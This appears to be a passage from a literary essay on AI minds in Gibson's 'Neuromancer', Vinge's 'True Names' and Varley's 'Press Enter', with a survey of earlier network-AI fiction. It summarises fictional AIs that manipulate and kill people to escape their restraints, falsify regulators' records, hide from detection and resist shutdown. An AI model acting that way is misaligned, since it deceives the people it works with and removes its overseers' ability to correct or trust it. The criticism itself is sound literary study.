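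When three Turing agents catch up with Case, they arrest him for conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence. One of them, Michèle, tells him that people dreamed of pacts with demons for thousands of years, but that such pacts are only now possible. She asks his price for helping the AI free itself and grow. Her argument for the Registry is the best anyone makes in the novel, and Case has no good answer. Wintermute then kills all three agents with the resort's machines.

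### How does Wintermute use people?

Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it recruits people to do it and works out what will motivate each of them. It gives Case his career back but also has poison put in his blood, and it gives Armitage a new personality. In Istanbul, Wintermute tries to talk to Case directly by calling a public telephone in his hotel. When Case hangs up and walks away, each telephone in the row rings once as he passes it.

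Wintermute takes more trouble with the founders of Zion, a Rastafarian settlement in orbit. It speaks to them as a voice from the babble of radio traffic and plays them "a mighty dub", a kind of reggae. Case thinks it searched their recordings and put together something they would like. The founders expect the last days of the world, and they know that false prophets are supposed to come too. They lend Molly and Case a ship anyway, but send a second ship to watch over it.

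Wintermute makes mistakes. It tries to speak to Case through a simulation of Linda Lee, finds that his feelings about her are too strong, and has to apologize and start again as somebody else. It tells him that it can't really plan as people do and that improvising is its greatest talent.

Wintermute is also ruthless. Molly learns that it killed the eight-year-old boy who had brought it the key to the locked room. When Armitage's personality collapses, Wintermute sends him into space in a lifeboat with the hatch open. Near the end, it needs Case to work faster than he otherwise could, so it tells him that he has to hate somebody, no matter whom.

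The hardware restraints work much better than the law does. Wintermute can't get past the password or the mechanical lock by itself, and both would probably have held if nobody had been willing to help. But Case helps because he wants his life back, Molly because it's her job, and 3Jane is bored enough to say the password.

### Does Wintermute want to be free?

The Flatline warns Case against guessing at a machine's reasons. "Real motive problem, with an AI," he says. "Not human, see?" He admits that he isn't human either but says he responds like one.

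Wintermute certainly wants to escape the Turing police's restrictions. But if Case is right that Marie-France built this desire into it, Wintermute is carrying out a dead woman's instructions. That makes it less like a rebel than like the Mailman, which also keeps following instructions after the people who gave them have lost interest or died. Nor does Wintermute expect to enjoy its freedom, since it tells Case that it won't exist after the union.

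Neuromancer doesn't want to merge with Wintermute, and tries to keep Case on the beach with Linda Lee so that he won't finish the job. SuperSummary, a study guide, rightly calls Neuromancer considerably less homicidal than Wintermute, but Case's brain activity stops while he is on the beach, and he would have died if he had stayed. Only Wintermute, then, has a built-in drive to be free, and it has been absorbed into the joined mind by the time that mind is free.

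When the joined mind appears in Case's hotel room, he asks whether it is running the world now and whether it is God. "Things aren't different," it says. "Things are things." It says it talks to its own kind. SuperSummary takes this to mean that the mind changes nothing and has better things to do than deal with humans.

The novel doesn't entirely support this. The joined mind has arranged payment for the people who helped it and has altered the records of the Turing Registry, so the authority that polices artificial intelligences now depends on information supplied by one of them. It may have no interest in ruling anybody, but people have only its word for that and no way to make it keep its word. Case finds out what he has released only after releasing it, whereas Pollack had some chance to decide whether Erythrina should go on. When the conversation ends and the screen goes blank, Case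 packs his bags and then throws a steel star, a present from Molly, into the screen.

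## Did these stories change how fiction imagined machine minds?

Writers had imagined minds in networks before Vinge, Varley and Gibson did. Arthur C. Clarke published a story about one in 1965, and Thomas J. Ryan published a novel about another in 1977. The three later writers therefore can't have moved fiction from the single giant computer to the network by themselves, but "Neuromancer" probably did more than any earlier work to make the network the usual setting for machine minds.

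| First appeared | Work | Where its machine intelligence runs |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | Arthur C. Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" (short story) | The world's telephone exchanges |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones, "Colossus" (novel) | Two defense computers, one American and one Soviet |
| 1966 | Robert A. Heinlein, "The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress" (novel) | One computer on the Moon |
| 1967 | Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (short story) | Underground war computers that have linked up |
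| 1968 | "2001: A Space Odyssey" (film by Stanley Kubrick, novel by Clarke) | One computer aboard a spaceship |
| 1975 | John Brunner, "The Shockwave Rider" (novel) | No machine mind, but a program loose on a network |
| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, "The Adolescence of P-1" (novel) | Thousands of mainframes |
| 1981 | "True Names" | The System |
| June 1983 | "WarGames" (film) | One computer inside a mountain |
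| May 1984 | "Press Enter ■" | Unknown |
| July 1984 | "Neuromancer" | Two mainframes, then the matrix |
| October 1984 | "The Terminator" (film) | A military computer network |

### The single giant computer

The older pattern is clearest in HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in "2001". HAL kills four of the five crew. The survivor, Dave Bowman, climbs into the room that holds HAL's memory and pulls out the blocks one at a time, and HAL's mind gradually fails. A story can end this way only if the machine is in one place. In "Press Enter ■" it isn't, so Victor can only pull out the wiring of his own house.

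Jones had already ruled out this ending in "Colossus". The Americans seal a computer inside a mountain, give it control of their nuclear missiles, and deliberately leave themselves no way to interfere with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until they get it back, and then they rule the world together. Krešo Josić mentions the novel in *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, a 2024 University of Houston radio talk, as evidence that runaway artificial intelligence was an old idea when Vinge took it up. The novel also makes the end of "Neuromancer" look less new, since two separate computers join in Gibson's plot too.

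Heinlein's computer, Mike, becomes conscious after engineers keep adding hardware, giving him about one and a half times as many electronic "neurons" as a human brain has. Lisa Foo dismisses this theory of machine consciousness as baloney. Varley admired Heinlein and referred to his books in his own fiction, so Lisa may well be arguing with this novel.

A blog review from 2015, *"PRESS ENTER []" by John Varley*, contrasts Varley's mind with the one in Ellison's story. It describes Ellison's as an "omnipotent behemoth", while Varley's lurks at the edges of an early worldwide web and is more sinister for being so vague. The contrast fits the mood of the two stories, but Ellison's behemoth was networked too. It began as separate Chinese, Russian and American machines and linked itself together when it woke. So even in the 1960s, writers who wanted a very frightening computer tended to connect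 it to another one.

### Minds on networks before "True Names"

At the start of "Dial F for Frankenstein", every telephone in the world rings at once, and the people who answer hear only a strange noise. Engineers have just used satellites to join all the national telephone systems. Some of them realise that the exchanges contain about as many switches as a brain has neurons, and that connecting them may have taken the system past a critical point. They think the noise may have been something like a baby's first cry. By the time they finish talking, the network is interfering with banks and missiles, and nobody can turn it off.

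This closely resembles Kluge's theory in "Press Enter ■", which appeared nineteen years later, and Clarke's story also begins with an unexplained telephone call. In one way Clarke's version is more plausible, because telephone exchanges are connected to each other all day, which most home computers in 1984 were not. But Clarke's engineers don't explain why enough switches should produce a mind either. Clarke had reprinted the story in a 1972 collection, so Varley could easily have read it.

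"The Adolescence of P-1" is even closer to "True Names". Gregory Burgess, a Canadian student, writes a program, P-1, that breaks into other computers over telephone lines, copies itself there and hides. He thinks he has killed it, but three years later it sends him a message at work. It has spread to about 20,000 mainframes and become aware, and it explains that its instructions to seek more memory and avoid detection worked like hunger and fear. The Mailman also began as a small program that somebody wrote to grow and then lost track of. Vinge expected computers to improve much faster, though. P-1's mainframes have 5,800 megabytes of memory in total, roughly what an honest citizen in "True Names" has at home.

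Abbate calls "The Shockwave Rider" the only comparable fiction before "True Names". Her subject is online identity, and she has a good case there because Brunner's hero survives by inventing new identities in the government's computers. Brunner also writes about "tapeworms", programs that travel through the network and alter data, and computer security still uses his word "worm". But the computer in his novel is strictly a tool, as Abbate says herself, so Ryan is the better comparison for a machine with a mind.

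Vinge's own contribution was to make the Mailman slow to reply, which lets the reader take it for a person for most of the story. By contrast, P-1 chats with its maker at an ordinary speed, and Clarke's network starts causing trouble within hours of waking.

### The films of 1983 and 1984

Most people who encountered stories about dangerous computers in those years saw them at the cinema. In "WarGames", a teenager, David Lightman, has his home computer dial every telephone number in a California town, looking for a games company. He reaches a military computer instead and nearly starts a nuclear war by playing with it. When he hangs up, it calls him back. Although the telephone link makes the film look modern, the computer is old-fashioned because it stays inside its mountain, where David defeats it by talking to it. Abbate notes that "WarGames" and "Tron" (1982), unlike the early novels,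 are about people interacting with a computer rather than with each other.

Skynet, the machine intelligence in "The Terminator", is a defense system like Colossus, but a soldier from the future describes it as "hooked into everything". The film came out only three months after "Neuromancer", too soon to have borrowed from it. Skynet became more like a network as the series went on. In the third film (2003), the heroes set out to destroy its central computer and find that it doesn't have one, because it is software running on millions of ordinary machines in offices and homes. This resembles the idea in "Press Enter ■", but by 2003 computer viruses had made it familiar, and the growth of the Internet may have changed fiction more than any story did.

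### Did the three authors influence each other?

Varley and Gibson almost certainly didn't use each other's stories, because the two came out two months apart and a paperback takes longer than that to write and print. Varley could have seen the matrix in Gibson's "Burning Chrome" (1982), but nobody in "Press Enter ■" enters a computer world, and Lisa uses computers by typing.

"True Names" came out early enough to influence both "Press Enter ■" and "Neuromancer". SciFi Mind's *True Names by Vernor Vinge*, a review written after Vinge's death in 2024, says that people regard the story as the inspiration for Gibson's cyberspace. It is hard to find any statement from Gibson about whether he had read it. He has often said that he got the idea for cyberspace from watching teenagers at video arcades. When McCaffery asked how much other media had influenced him, he answered, "Probably more than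 fiction."

The best evidence is in the novel itself. In chapter 21, the AI Neuromancer tells Case that people once dreamed of calling up demons by learning their names, and that this "is real in another way" now, because Case's business is to learn the names of programs that their owners want to hide, their "True names". Blustein (2003) argues that the speech seems out of place unless Gibson meant it to acknowledge Vinge. The argument has some merit, since Vinge opens his story with the same thought, that sorcerers used to fear for their true names and that computers have made people worry about them again. But the phrase alone proves little, because Ursula K. Le Guin had made true names familiar to fantasy readers in the 1960s. Blustein also suspects a dig at Vinge in "Count Zero", Gibson's next novel, where an editor complains about a writer's gray prose on "Mass Man". This is much less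 convincing, since the description doesn't sound like Vinge at all.

Gibson probably knew "True Names", but he didn't take his machine minds from it. Wintermute is a schemer with a legal owner and limited Swiss citizenship, while the Mailman is a lost security program. If Gibson borrowed anything, it was the setting inside a computer network.

### What did later writers take from them?

Vinge liked to tell interviewers, including Salon's for *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, about a friend who read "True Names" when it was new and found it "too far out". Four years later she reread it and called it "really too conventional". This is only one reader's reaction, but "Neuromancer" was published during those four years.

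Paul Brians (2016), in *Study Materials*, his notes for a university course, says it would be more precise to say that people used "Neuromancer" to create a sensation than that the novel created one. The writer Bruce Sterling and other associates of Gibson declared that a new kind of science fiction had made the ordinary kind obsolete, which gave them a reason to forget about Clarke and Ryan. Cyberpunk is still associated with machine minds in networks. In *AI Narratives*, a history of stories about intelligent machines from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the chapter on networks is Anna McFarlane's "AI and Cyberpunk Networks".

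The influence of "True Names" is easiest to document among programmers, most of whom were interested in the Other Plane and the hidden names. Abbate gives several examples. The designers of Habitat, Lucasfilm's 1985 online game, put Vinge's face on its currency. Tim May, a former Intel physicist who wanted cryptography to free people from governments, used the phrase "True Name" in his 1988 "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto". Kirstie Bellman and Christopher Landauer, however, cited the story for its artificial inhabitants. They argued that virtual worlds would need software agents with a more "open-ended purpose", although the story's own artificial mind, the Mailman, is dangerous.

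*1981 年の「予言」* (2019) ("The 'Prophecy' of 1981"), a recommendation in a Japanese computing society's magazine, credits "True Names" with preparing the way for "Neuromancer" and the manga "Ghost in the Shell". The manga has a similar mind, a government program that becomes aware on the network, though its later wish to merge with somebody is more like Wintermute's. But the Japanese translation of "True Names" came out in 1989, the year the manga began, so any influence may have come through Gibson.

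### Gibson's sequels

Gibson soon abandoned the idea of a single mind that is the whole matrix. In "Count Zero" (1986), set some years later, hackers meet beings in the matrix that present themselves as the gods of Haitian voodoo. "Mona Lisa Overdrive" (1988) explains that these beings are pieces of the joined mind from "Neuromancer". That mind was whole for only a moment before it met the mind from the Centauri system that it mentions to Case. Its center then failed and it broke into pieces, which took the forms of gods because those suited them best.

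Gibson's sequels advance the idea of machine minds, though the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gibson, William*, which finds them more sophisticated as novels, says they "inevitably fail to advance much further". Clarke's engineers and Kluge both assume that if a network becomes conscious, it will be a single mind. But a network's parts may be far apart and doing different things, so a crowd of minds that sometimes cooperate is at least as likely. Few writers had thought of this before Gibson.

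### Vinge's singularity

Vinge wrote about the subject in a 1993 nonfiction paper, "The Coming Technological Singularity". His singularity is the point when something more intelligent than people begins to improve itself, after which nobody can predict what happens. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the concept influential and says later science fiction has often dealt with it.

The paper lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Somebody might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than people; large computer networks, "and their associated users", might "wake up"; people might become superhuman through very close links to computers; or biologists might improve the brain. In "True Names", the Mailman is an example of the first, and Pollack and Erythrina at the height of their power are examples of the third. Vinge left the second, which is roughly Kluge's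 theory, out of the story but took it seriously in the paper.

Vinge's mention of users makes a large difference, however. Kluge hoped to create a mind from home computers that had none, while Vinge's network already includes millions of human minds and only has to help them work together better than before. Vinge told Salon around 1999 that open-source software, which thousands of programmers write together over the Internet, offered hope that this kind of collective intelligence was growing. Such an intelligence is easier to believe in than a mind arising from a critical mass of home computers, but it is also less frightening, and it isn't clear that the network would be aware of anything.

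### Fear of connection, and Lisa Foo's death

Academic critics of "Press Enter ■" have focused mainly on what happens to its human characters. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles discussed the story in "The Life Cycle of Cyborgs" (1993), which Hollinger (2001) recommends very highly in *Doing It for Ourselves*. Hayles finds in the story a phobic reaction to the connection between people and the network, which she calls "an unbearable form of intimacy". In her reading, Victor is connected to the network from the moment he answers the first recorded call.

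The reading explains a lot, including why Victor later worries about his water pipes. It also identifies a change that the network made. People fear Colossus from a distance, as they would a dictator, but Varley's machine mind is already in the house. "Phobic" is a little unfair to Victor, though, because a phobia is a fear out of proportion to the danger, and three people he knew are dead. He was also a recluse before the telephone rang, and the connection does him good for a while because it brings him Lisa.

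Lisa dies the worst death in the story, after a microwave oven with its safety lock disabled burns her. Donna Haraway, a theorist of science and feminism, objected to this "excessive destruction" in a 1992 essay. Her earlier "Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985) had praised Varley's Gaea, a living artificial world that is also a mad old goddess. According to *On SF & Donna Haraway*, a blog's extracts from a book about her, Haraway felt compelled to rewrite both Lisa and the story, and wanted a "non-ending" rather than a happy one.

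In "Press Enter ■", Kluge and Osborne die by gunshot, quickly and out of sight, but the story lingers on Lisa's body while she is alive, including her breast implants, and then destroys it. Varley could answer that a horror story has to hurt and that he made Lisa its cleverest character, but neither point explains why the men are treated differently. "True Names" shows that this wasn't simply how people wrote at the time. Abbate praises its relative freedom from gender stereotypes, and its best hacker is an old woman who survives, perhaps for thousands of years.

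Readers also disagree about whether Varley's technology has dated. The 2015 blog review reports that the novelist Orson Scott Card praised the story as believable, while Strahan, writing about fifteen years later, thought it had aged badly. The reviewer agrees with Strahan and blames the 8-bit computers. But Kluge deliberately chose weak machines to stand in for neurons, and one part of the story has become more believable with time, because many ovens and refrigerators now connect to the outside world.

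### Reassessments since 2024

About thirty years after "True Names", Abbate wrote that self-aware programs with desires of their own were the only technical part of the story that seemed "nowhere near achievement". She added that few people seemed to fear an attack by one. Josić took a different view in 2024, writing that the era of intelligent machines had arrived and that the warnings in Minsky's afterword "echo with striking accuracy". He doesn't say that today's programs are aware, and the warnings don't depend on their being aware.

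Varley died on December 10, 2025, and his obituaries suggest that his colleagues valued other work more than "Press Enter ■". In *John Varley, 1947-2025* (2025), the novelist Michael Swanwick wrote that he "exploded into science fiction like a phoenix" in the mid-1970s, and described his stories from that decade. Amazing Stories' *John Varley 1947* lists the novel "The Ophiuchi Hotline", the "Titan" series and "The Persistence of Vision" as perhaps his best-known work. David Brin called him one of the greatest science fiction authors of all time, in a tribute Grossberg quotes in *R.I.P., John Varley, a cutting-edge Heinleinesque sf writer and Prometheus winner*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry, updated five days after his death, still describes his work of the 1980s as less innovative than readers had hoped.

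This seems right about machine minds. Characters in Varley's early stories record their memories and are brought back from the dead with them, years before Gibson's Dixie Flatline, and those stories probably mattered more to other writers than Kluge's theory did. Varley also moved away from the network in his novel "Steel Beach" (1992), which is about a Central Computer that runs everything on the Moon and becomes suicidal.

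An Apple TV series is about to bring "Neuromancer" to a much larger audience. Apple showed a trailer at Comic-Con in July 2026 (Murphy, *'Neuromancer' Trailer*, 2026). The ten episodes start on January 22, 2027, with Callum Turner as Case and Briana Middleton as Molly, according to the news agency ANI's *Neuromancer Series* (2026). The official description mentions a damaged super-hacker and "a web of digital espionage and high-stakes crime", but no artificial intelligence.
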